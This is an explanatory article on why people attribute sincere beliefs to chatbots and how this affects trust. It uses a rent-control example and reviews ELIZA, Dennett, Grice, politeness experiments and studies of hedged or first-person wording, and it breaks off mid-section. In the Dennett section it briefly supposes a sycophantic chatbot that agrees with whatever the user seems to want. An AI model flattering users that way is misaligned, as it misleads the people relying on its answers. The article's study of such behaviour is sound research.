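# Why people attribute sincere beliefs to chatbots, and how this shapes trust in what they say

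## What it means to take a chatbot at its word

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's widely used chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model ("model" for short), a system that developers train on huge amounts of text to continue text. Chatbots write in the first person and use phrases like "I think" and "in my view", which many people take as reports of what the chatbot believes, as they would if a person said them. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction study why people interpret chatbots this way, whether they are right to, and how it affects their trust. Their work covers three separate questions that are easy to confuse: what people say they believe about chatbots, how people act on chatbots' statements, and what is true of the models.

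Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Do you think rent control works?" and it answers, "I think it mostly backfires." (Rent control is a legal cap on rents or rent increases.) People do ask chatbots questions in this form. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of how to measure models' political stance, took its question templates from real users' messages, including "Do you think that X?"

The user could take the answer in at least four ways:

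1. It is the model's own view. Something in the system has weighed the matter and come down against rent control.
2. It is a summary of what experts say, and "I think" is a turn of phrase.
3. It is the company's line, the thing the developer prefers its product to say about housing policy.
4. It is text produced to fit the request. The user asked for an opinion, so the model wrote a sentence in the shape of one.

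The wording fits all four equally well. What the user may conclude about rent control is very different in each case.

### What each reading is worth as evidence

The answer is evidence about rent control only so far as the chatbot would have answered differently had rent control worked differently. Probability theory puts a number on this, the likelihood ratio, which is the fraction in this formula:

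$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{rent control backfires})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{rent control works})}$$

Suppose a chatbot would answer that rent control backfires 80% of the time if that were true, and 20% of the time if rent control worked. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so a user who started at even odds should become 80% confident that rent control backfires. If the chatbot would give that answer 80% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the user's confidence should not change, however confident the answer sounds.

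A chatbot's summary of expert opinion is about as good as evidence as the opinion itself, minus whatever the summary loses. The user can also check it against published sources. On rent control, for example, the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* (2024) reports a poll of US economists about a proposed 5% cap on yearly rent rises by large landlords. Weighted by confidence, 72% agreed that the cap would substantially reduce the number of apartments for rent over ten years, and only 2% agreed that it would make middle-income Americans substantially better off. Kholodilin's *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024) reviews the published studies and finds that controls slow the growth of controlled rents but have a wide range of adverse effects. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Do rent controls work?* (2026) draws on that review and describes some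 of these effects: fewer homes to rent, worse maintenance, and tenants who stay in homes that no longer suit them.

"It mostly backfires" is a defensible summary of rent control, but it leaves out the benefit to sitting tenants and the question of whether moving money from landlords to tenants is worth the downsides. No study can settle that question, which the Institute for Fiscal Studies treats as a political choice. Experts also disagree about rent control. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *How tax reform would make rent controls feasible to deliver* argues that rent control combined with tax reform is a viable way to lower rents. The summary's accuracy also depends on the summaries it draws on, and these differ. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reports that every study in Kholodilin's review found a smaller rental supply, while *Rent controls do far more harm than good, comprehensive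 review finds*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, counts 12 studies out of 16.

If the answer is the model's own view, its reliability depends on how well the model judges such questions, so the user would want to see its track record. A good judge can improve on a simple count of expert opinions, for instance by giving weak studies less weight. But the model learned about rent control from texts those same experts wrote, so a user who reads the economists and then gets the same answer from the chatbot does not have independent confirmation.

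If a chatbot's answer on rent control were only its company's line, it would carry information about the company and almost none about housing. The suspicion has some basis. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. But that goal gives the company little reason to attack rent control. Redfin's *Roughly 4 in 5 U.S. Residents Believe There Should Be Caps* (2024) puts support for limits on rent increases at 82%, and a firm worried about its reputation would do better to have no opinion. In February 2025 OpenAI also told its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. If a company's line appears anywhere, it would probably appear in the replies that decline to take a side.

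Text written to fit a request has no value as evidence if the model would have written the opposite just as readily. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 political propositions, sometimes requesting a particular side. When asked for support, the models gave it in at least half of their responses on 97.2% to 100% of the propositions, depending on the model. When asked for opposition, they did so on 98.1% to 100%. A chatbot's essay against rent control therefore shows little more than that someone asked for it.

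The user in the example didn't tell the chatbot which side to take, though, and the same study's results for neutral wording were more mixed. GPT had a majority response on 84 of the 107 propositions, but on 77 of those the response was neutral or ambivalent. Claude had a majority response on 52 and DeepSeek on 49. So a neutrally worded question sometimes brings out a steady tendency, but for some models it doesn't on about half of the issues.

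### How the answer comes about

The developer first trains the model to predict what comes next in a document, using an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web forums. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why prediction teaches so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it needs some representation of what each believes and wants. After this stage, known as pre-training, the model can continue text in the voices of many speakers. On rent control, these presumably include economists, tenants' campaigners and people complaining about their landlords, who would finish the sentence "I think rent control..." quite differently.

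Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a steady manner and rules of conduct. The developer trains the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developer prefers. According to Marks and colleagues, this selects and refines one character from the many that the model can already simulate. This character is the chatbot's persona, which consists of its name, tone, stated views and way of speaking about itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that post-training assembles the persona from fragments of many speakers. If that is right, "I think it mostly backfires" may not express the view of any single author in the training text.

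Companies publish some of their aims for this stage. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. General values like these do not determine the Assistant's position on rent control.

A chatbot's answers also depend on instructions that the user normally never sees. A business that builds a service on a model usually writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) explains that a system prompt can describe a persona for the model to adopt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a chain of command, in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. A landlords' association and a tenants' union could therefore each build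 a housing adviser on the same model, and the two advisers could answer the same question differently.

Only then does the model write, one word at a time. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for fragments of words called tokens). The software draws one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If $c$ stands for everything that precedes the answer, the probability of an answer made of the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

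$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

When a chatbot's reply so far reads "I think it mostly", the next word might be "backfires" with a probability of 0.7 or "works" with a probability of 0.1. The chatbot picks a word at random according to these probabilities, and the model continues from the text that now includes it, so the rest of the reply will tend to support whichever word was picked. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) calls the combination of model, sampling and user interface a "simulator", and holds that a character the simulator plays can appear to have beliefs even where it would be wrong to attribute them to the system.

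Every one of these steps can change the stated view without any change in rents, landlords or tenants. The view can shift with a different mix of training text, a different preference in post-training, a new system prompt or a different random draw. It can also shift with the user's wording, which is part of $c$. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared matched questions that differed in politically loaded terms or in the assumptions built into them. The models' stated stance moved towards the side that the wording signalled, and for some models and formats the loaded terms reversed it. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) placed arguments for or against a claim in the prompt. On some propositions the models' stances varied widely, even when their first response had strongly favoured one side. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some stances reversed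 from one language to another, and suggests this is likely because a prompt in Chinese, for example, gives the Chinese part of the training text more influence.

The answers are still somewhat consistent. The same study tested nine models on 24 issues, and in 118 of the 216 combinations the stance held under every way of prompting that the researchers tried. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put models through role-plays with four stages of mounting pressure, and their political alignment scores moved little, by an average of at most 3.63 on a 20-point scale. The models hedged a lot but rarely changed sides. A model's broad leaning therefore seems fairly stable, but its answer to a particular question, such as the one the user in the example asked, is much less so.

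Facts about housing reach the answer by fewer routes. They come through studies in the training text, post-training that rewards accuracy and, if the chatbot can search the web, the pages it retrieves.

### Belief, sincerity, trust and their neighbours

A *belief* is the state of taking a claim to be true, and speakers can state positions they don't believe. A student assigned to argue against rent control in a debate will say that it backfires, but may privately believe the opposite. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that belief in its fullest sense requires the capacity to check one's words against the world and update them. Whether models have beliefs is disputed. *Belief attribution* is a listener's judgment that a speaker holds a belief. If the student privately disagrees with the assigned position, a visitor who thinks the student is sincere attributes a belief the student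 does not hold.

An *assertion* is a speech act that claims that something is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007). An actor playing a landlord can say "rent control ruined this city" on stage without claiming that it did. The line is a *performative statement*, which the speaker and the audience both understand is not the speaker's own view. An essay that a user asks a chatbot to write is also a performative statement.

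An assertion is *sincere* if the speaker believes it, but people can mislead with words they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* describes a speaker who reports that a car was parked outside Mrs Jones's house overnight. The speaker believes this, but says it to create a false suspicion of adultery. If insincerity means intending to mislead the hearer about the facts, the speaker is insincere despite believing the report.

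A statement is *honest* if it matches what the speaker believes and *accurate* if it matches the facts. Suppose a tenant tells a friend, in good faith, that the rent controls Germany introduced in 2015 lowered average rents within a year. She is honest but mistaken, since the Institute for Fiscal Studies cites research that found no effect on average rents after about a year. Suppose also that a landlords' lobbyist tells a committee that rent control shrinks the supply of housing. He privately thinks it has no effect on supply, and says otherwise because his client pays him to, but on the evidence his claim is accurate. A committee that cared only about housing would do better to listen to him on this occasion. Over many statements honesty matters more, because whatever makes an honest and well-informed speaker right about one question will also help with the next.

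*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that something will work, while *trust* also involves treating it as answerable for what it says. A tenant who uses an online calculator to find her maximum legal rent relies on it, and if the figure turns out to be wrong, she stops using it. If a housing adviser gave her the same wrong figure, she could demand an explanation and might feel let down. People can rely on a chatbot as she relies on the calculator, because it has usually been right, without thinking it believes anything.

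*Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human traits, including mental states, to something that is not human. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) distinguish this tendency from human-like wording in a system's output. They sorted ChatGPT responses, including 2,000 from a public collection of user chats, into 17 kinds of human-like expression. One kind covers statements that refer to a thought process, and their example begins with "I think". People can anthropomorphise a machine that produces no words at all, as when a driver accuses a stalled car of spite. They can also read human-like wording without attributing any thought to the chatbot, as when a user takes "I think it mostly backfires" to be a stock phrase.

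## Why conversation leads people to attribute beliefs

People attributed thoughts to chatbots long before language models existed. The first well-known case is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Philosophers and psychologists have several explanations. Some explain belief attribution itself, while others explain only related responses, such as politeness, liking or a readiness to accept what a chatbot says.

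### ELIZA

ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains that the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, cut the sentence up around them and fitted the pieces into a stock pattern. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", it could drop the opening, swap the pronouns and print "What makes you think I hate you". It needed almost no information about the world to do this.

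Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes entirely from the patient, and that ELIZA's users likewise assumed the program had knowledge, insight and reasoning ability.

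A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told a story that writers on chatbots still repeat. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA as the ancestor of today's chatbots, quotes his 1976 recollection that he was startled by how deeply people became involved with DOCTOR and "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". People now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

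The secretary's request is weak evidence that she thought the program had a mind. She may have wanted privacy from her employer, as she would have when writing in a diary. Weizenbaum also told new users to pretend throughout that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of what looked like belief may have been the pretence he had asked for. Other users, who were hard to convince that no human was typing the replies, mistook the program for a person, which is different from believing that a program has thoughts.

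DOCTOR mostly asked questions and asserted very little, so its users had few claims to take as its beliefs. They mainly credited it with understanding them. A chatbot that says "I think rent control mostly backfires" also gives its user a belief to attribute to it.

### Predicting a complicated system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the attribution of beliefs as a way of predicting what a system will do. People can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, but it is much easier to rely on its design and expect it to ring at the time someone set. With a more complicated system, they can take what Dennett called the *intentional stance* and treat it as an agent that has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win and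 has noticed the threat to its queen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that taking this stance doesn't commit anyone to a view of what the system is really like.

Treating a chatbot as if it had beliefs works quite well for predicting what it will say. A user who has been told by a chatbot that rent control "mostly backfires" can predict that it will also criticize a rent freeze, and nobody could make that prediction by working through the model's parameters by hand. Such predictions should often succeed within one conversation, because the model continues from text that already contains its first answer.

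Attributing beliefs to a chatbot is a less reliable way to predict what it will say from one conversation to the next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for models, but finds that their beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. If people attribute beliefs because it helps them predict, a user who saw a chatbot argue both sides of rent control on the same day should attribute fewer beliefs to it. Most users see only their own conversations, though, and may never notice such contradictions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls the stance a harmless shortcut for thermostats, but holds that it creates confusion about language models, because their output is sophisticated enough that people keep attributing beliefs to them long after this has stopped being merely convenient.

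Dennett's account explains why attributing beliefs is useful better than it explains why people do it so readily. It also involves belief only in a thin sense, since a chess player can say "it thinks I'm going to take the queen" without supposing that the program could mean anything sincerely. A user who only wants good predictions could instead expect the chatbot to agree with whatever the user seems to want. If the model is sycophantic, this could predict its answers about housing better than attributing any belief about housing to it would.

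### Knowledge, prediction and company

*On Seeing Human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more. The first is that people know much more about humans than about other kinds of agent, so they reason from the human case unless a better model comes to mind. The other two are people's desire to understand and predict what is around them, and their desire for company.

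All three can vary from one user to the next, which makes the theory easier to test than Dennett's. Users who know how a model produces text should attribute fewer beliefs to it than those who don't, and lonely users should attribute more. Users should also attribute more beliefs to an erratic chatbot, since it gives them more to explain. Dennett's account suggests they would attribute fewer if the chatbot were so erratic that attributing beliefs to it no longer helped predict what it does.

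The In-Mind article *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, by researchers who study how people take advice from chatbots, describes something like the first two factors. It calls treating AI like a person a "coping strategy" for dealing with a system too complex to understand. People use the frame of reference they know best, which is other people.

One difficulty for the theory is the role it gives to knowledge. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that some responses to chatbots, such as feeling reassured when one "listens", also occur in experienced users and persist after people accept that the system has no inner life. Macrine's explanation is that throughout human evolution only living bodies produced fluent, responsive conversation, so human brains treat it as a sign of an agent, whatever the person knows. If this is right, courses on how language models work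 will change these responses very little, and redesigning the chatbots will change them more. Macrine presents this as a hypothesis and predicts that people's responses will depend on a system's human-like signals rather than on their stated beliefs about it.

The wish for company does little to explain why people attribute beliefs to chatbots. A lonely user gains something by thinking a chatbot cares about her, but nothing obvious by thinking it has a settled view of rent control. Of the three factors, reasoning from the human case bears most directly on belief, because people who say "I think" usually believe what they say.

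### Working out what a remark means

In the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, understanding what someone says involves attributing beliefs to them. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating. A cooperative speaker says only what she believes and has evidence for, gives as much information as the listener needs, keeps to the point and is clear. Listeners use this assumption to infer what the speaker meant from her words.

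Suppose a user pastes some reviews of a landlord into a chatbot and asks, "Is he a good landlord?" The chatbot answers, "He is very punctual about collecting the rent." Most people would take this as a no. On Grice's account they reason roughly as follows, usually without noticing:

1. The sentence is about collecting rent, and doesn't answer the question as it stands.
2. The speaker is presumably trying to answer it.
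3. A speaker who thought he was a good landlord would have said so.
4. So the speaker thinks he is a bad landlord, and expects me to see that.

The listener can't get to "no" without steps 3 and 4, which are both about what the speaker thinks. This explanation ties belief attribution to ordinary reading more closely than Dennett's account or the three-factor theory does. It also predicts that users will attribute beliefs to a chatbot more when it hints, jokes or leaves something out, and less when it lists facts. Weizenbaum's boat example fits too, since the patient makes sense of an odd request by finding a purpose behind it.

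Irony is a good test, because a listener has to decide whether a speaker said something false on purpose. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) gave 59 Mandarin speakers short written exchanges. In one, a person says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told about half of the participants that the replies came from another human and the rest that they came from an AI companion. Both groups read the same replies, all written by the researchers.

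Participants later sorted the mismatched replies by what they thought had happened. The 30 people in the human group called a reply ironic 842 times and a misunderstanding 177 times. The 29 people in the AI group called a reply ironic 634 times and a misunderstanding 455 times. Irony was the most common reading of the AI's replies, so people often thought it was saying false things on purpose. But they attributed replies to misunderstanding much more often than the human group did.

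Rao and colleagues also measured a late brain wave that they associate with rejecting the literal meaning and finding a deliberate one. It was smaller for the AI's irony than for the human's, which they take as a sign that people attributed less intention to the AI. But among people who read the AI's replies, the wave was also smaller in those who rated AI as more sincere, which they interpret as a sign of easier comprehension. A smaller wave can't easily support both conclusions, so the sorting task is the better evidence.

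The result also counts against Macrine's prediction. Both groups saw the same human-like signals, but telling people that the speaker was an AI changed their interpretation. However, the participants read other people's exchanges, and Macrine's hypothesis is about live conversation, where the signals may have a stronger effect.

Grice's theory doesn't fully explain why people attribute beliefs to chatbots. A passenger who hears a recorded voice say "Mind the gap" understands it without attributing any intention to the loudspeaker, because the railway company meant it. A chatbot user could likewise treat the developer as the speaker, or play along as people do with a character in a story. So the user needs the idea of someone who holds a belief to interpret a chatbot's remark, but doesn't have to conclude that the chatbot holds it.

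### Accepting what a speaker says

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, developed *truth-default theory* to explain why people are bad at spotting lies. According to Levine, people normally presume that others are being honest, and they don't consider deception until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. The presumption makes sense because most people are honest most of the time. People should tend to presume that a chatbot is honest too, since it has no obvious motive to mislead them about a topic such as rent control and shows no signs of nervousness.

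This explains why users accept what a chatbot tells them. But people can accept information without attributing beliefs to its source, as the tenant does when she relies on an online rent calculator. Levine's theory explains why people rarely question a speaker's sincerity, but not why they would treat a chatbot as a speaker.

Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that listeners check what they are told. If people believed everything they heard, liars would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile. People still listen to each other, so they must have ways of protecting themselves. They judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already know. Much of this checking takes little effort, so a listener can be vigilant without feeling suspicious.

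People seem to check what chatbots tell them. In an experiment that In-Mind describes, participants estimating quantities gave ChatGPT's advice more weight when it came with an explanation, but less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. Rao and colleagues cite earlier brain recordings in which people reacted less strongly to a nonsensical statement when they thought a language model had written it, and more strongly to a grammatical error. This would make sense if people expect models to be unreliable about facts and good at grammar. Weizenbaum noticed something similar in ELIZA's users, who made excuses for its odd replies only up to a point. If they had to make too many excuses, their whole image of the speaker could change to "He is not, after all, as smart as I thought".

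But these checks are mostly on competence. A user who discounts a chatbot's estimate because its reasoning looks weak may still think the chatbot means what it says. Even a user who suspects a chatbot of lying has attributed a belief to it, because lying is saying something one believes is false. Vigilance therefore limits how much of a chatbot's output people accept, but has little effect on whether they attribute beliefs to it.

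### Belief or social habit?

All of these theories allow that people might really think a machine has a mind. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues came to a different view in the 1990s. They ran a long series of experiments, called "computers are social actors", in which people applied human social rules to ordinary desktop computers.

Their best-known experiment was about politeness. People tend to give a kinder opinion of someone to that person's face than when a third party asks. In a 1994 study, Nass and colleagues tested whether the same holds for computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the design in detail. Students worked through 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The program told every student that eight answers were correct, and praised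 its own teaching. Ten students then rated its performance on the same computer, and ten others did so on an identical computer in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The program had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I".

Nass and colleagues got the same result in another study, with 30 people and computers that spoke. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a paper on relationships between people and health apps, reports that participants later denied having been polite to a machine.

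Nass's interpretation changed during the 1990s. The abstract of his 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, presented the early results as evidence that even people who know computers well "exhibit anthropomorphism". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) concluded instead that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, and that anthropomorphism can't explain the results. On this view, a cue such as praise or a question triggers a lifelong habit before people consider whether it makes sense with a computer.

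Politeness to the programmer may not explain the students' behavior. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) told some participants that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. If people always had the programmer in mind, the two groups should have responded alike, but they didn't. People's sense of who is speaking may have changed since then. According to the encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors*, Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that users of cloud services focus more on the company behind the service than on the machine in front of them. A chatbot is also a cloud service, so some users may take its opinions as the company's.

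The participants' denials show that they didn't endorse the idea of a computer with feelings, but they may still have had the idea briefly while filling in the form. People often can't say why they gave a particular rating, and may be embarrassed to admit that they spared a machine's feelings. Nass and Moon's conclusion is stronger if anthropomorphism means a considered belief than if it includes a passing impression.

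Someone who is polite to a chatbot out of habit will thank it and rate it generously. Someone who thinks it believes that rent control backfires will also expect it to criticise a rent freeze, will be puzzled if it praises one the next day, and may ask why it changed its mind. The politeness experiments measured ratings but not these expectations, so they are good evidence about politeness and liking but only indirect evidence about whether people attribute beliefs to chatbots.

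### The failed replication

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. The original study's test statistic suggests a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. The new study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap a third that size.

Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, and a machine that chatted about its own performance was a surprise. Studies of other technologies seem to offer limited support for this. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Novelty explains these results only if chatbots were already familiar by 2003 while a robot was still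 a novelty in 2016.

Alternatively, the original result may have been partly or wholly luck, since each group had only ten people. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may now assume all computers share their data, in which case they may have been polite on both machines. The ratings are compatible with this, as both groups' averages were close to the polite group's 5.6 in 1994 and well above the frank group's 4.5. But students in different countries, three decades apart, might use a rating scale differently, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

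A program that takes turns and praises itself no longer seems to be enough to make people polite. Modern chatbots have far more human-like features, and people may still respond to those. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that the label also matters, since people behaved more sociably towards the same interviewer when they thought it was human than when they thought it was a computer.

If novelty is the explanation, some responses to chatbots should fade as people get used to them, and there are signs of this. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of a chatbot's likability and of their intimacy with it fell with each conversation. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* partly replicated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still gave people a stronger sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in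 the original study. Macrine's hypothesis predicts no such fading, because it attributes the response to the signals themselves, not their novelty.

Both studies measured how people felt about a chatbot, though, and the tendency to attribute beliefs to it may not fade in the same way. If Grice is right, a user who reads "He is very punctual about collecting the rent" has to work out what the speaker thinks of the landlord, even after years of using chatbots.

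## When an answer is read as the model's own view

Some answers sound more like a personal view than others. "Rent control tends to reduce the number of homes for rent" could come from an encyclopedia, while "I'd vote against it" sounds like somebody's opinion. Researchers have tested several cues that might explain the difference: the word "I", a spoken voice, expressions of doubt, a warm manner, and what people hear about chatbots before they use one. Most of these cues had some effect, but the experiments mainly measured how human-like a chatbot seemed and how much people trusted or relied on it. They rarely asked whether people thought it was giving its own view, so much of the evidence on that question is indirect.

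### The word "I" and a spoken voice

An obvious reason people might read an answer as the chatbot's own view is that it uses the word "I". Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested the word's effect on 2,165 US adults in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. Each person put 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a chatbot, though the researchers had fixed the answers in advance. The answers began "Here's what I found" for about half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest. About half of each group also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers aloud.

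The system's use of "I" had no detectable effect on how human-like people found it or how trustworthy they rated it overall. But with "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, and its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but made its career advice sound subjective. If so, the careers result is weak evidence that people took the advice as a personal view and discounted it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested.

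The voice had more effect. It raised ratings of human-likeness, though by less than one point on a scale that runs to 25, and people who heard it generally rated the answers as more accurate. It had no detectable effect on overall trustworthiness.

"Here's what I found" is a weak test of whether people hear an opinion, because a librarian could say it when passing on other people's claims. Participants may also have stopped reading the phrase, as Cohn and colleagues point out, because they saw the same opening 20 times. The voice, by contrast, lasted for the whole answer. So the pronoun alone seems to have little effect, but "I think" or "I'd vote against it" might have more.

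Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, found the same pattern among 1,530 US adults. The voice made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, while the word "I" had no general effect. They found no sign that the effects of these cues differed between generations, but the youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like than older people did and trusted it less.

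### "I think" and doubt

"I think" marks a claim as the speaker's own and also signals some doubt. Someone who says "I think the clinic closes at five" is less sure than someone who says "The clinic closes at five." If an experiment added "I think" to a chatbot's answer and people relied on the answer less, researchers couldn't tell whether they were reacting to the doubt or to the claim being presented as the chatbot's own. A better test would keep the level of doubt the same and vary whether it is attributed to the chatbot or to someone else.

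Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, came close to testing this. They gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. One of these groups saw plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers opened with doubt, phrased personally in one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") and impersonally in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

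| | Plain answers | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Personal doubt ("I'm not sure") made people agree with the AI significantly less than plain answers did, and get more questions right. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. These results give weaker support than they seem to for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the perspective matters, because the two kinds of doubt didn't differ significantly from each other on agreement, confidence or accuracy, only on how much people wanted to use the system.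 When the researchers compared doubtful and plain answers within each group, agreement fell more with the impersonal wording, from 84.7% to 70.9%, than with the personal wording, from 79.5% to 73.4%. Expressing doubt clearly reduces reliance, but it's uncertain whether saying "I" adds to the effect.

The "I" may matter more for how people explain the doubt. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. In the "I'm not sure" group, 20.7% attributed it to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the "It's not clear" group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This is some of the most direct evidence that first-person wording leads people to attribute an internal state to the chatbot. It doesn't show that they attributed a belief, because a thermometer can have limitations without having beliefs. Both groups also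 rated the system about equally human-like. A few participants suggested, more cynically, that the system hedged to avoid liability or to seem more human.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when the answers opened with different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time whether it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or the impersonal "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", and 92% of the time whether it began with "I'm completely sure it's" or "With high certainty it's". Reliance rose with the confidence expressed, with no sign that the pronoun mattered. However, the figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the pronoun.

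Other research did find that the choice between first and third person matters. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an assistant called ShapeBot, in which people's reliance changed when "I think" replaced "ShapeBot thinks", and when "knows" replaced "thinks". But all of these phrases attribute a mental state to the system, so comparing them doesn't show whether people would rely differently on the same answer if it weren't presented as anyone's view.

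Some users take doubt as a sign of honesty. Aalborg University describes a study of 24 people in which one participant said of a chatbot, "It felt honest when it said 'I'm not sure'", and another lost trust as soon as the chatbot became too assertive. Overall, participants still rated the confident answers as more credible. People also infer confidence from cues other than wording. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports research by Colombatto and colleagues in which people thought AI systems were more confident when they answered quickly, even when this wasn't justified.

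A user who takes "I think it's likely" as a sincere report can still misjudge how much confidence it expresses. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that people and models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, attach to words such as "maybe" and "probably not". Models and people tended to agree on extremes such as "impossible" and disagree on hedges. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for a probability of 80% when a reader takes it to mean about 65%. The probabilities a model gave could also shift when the prompt changed from "he" to "she", or from English to Chinese. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may use the words differently.

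The word "likely" can be unreliable even when the chatbot and the user take it to mean the same probability. Suppose a chatbot says a rent cap will "likely" reduce building, and both it and the user take this to mean 80%. The user would still need to know how often the chatbot's "likely" claims come true, which might be 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' expressions of confidence were a poor guide to their accuracy.

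### Warmth and competence

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's whole manner. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 interactions, for a total of more than 2,000. About half of the participants used versions of a Gemini model instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. The rest used versions that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

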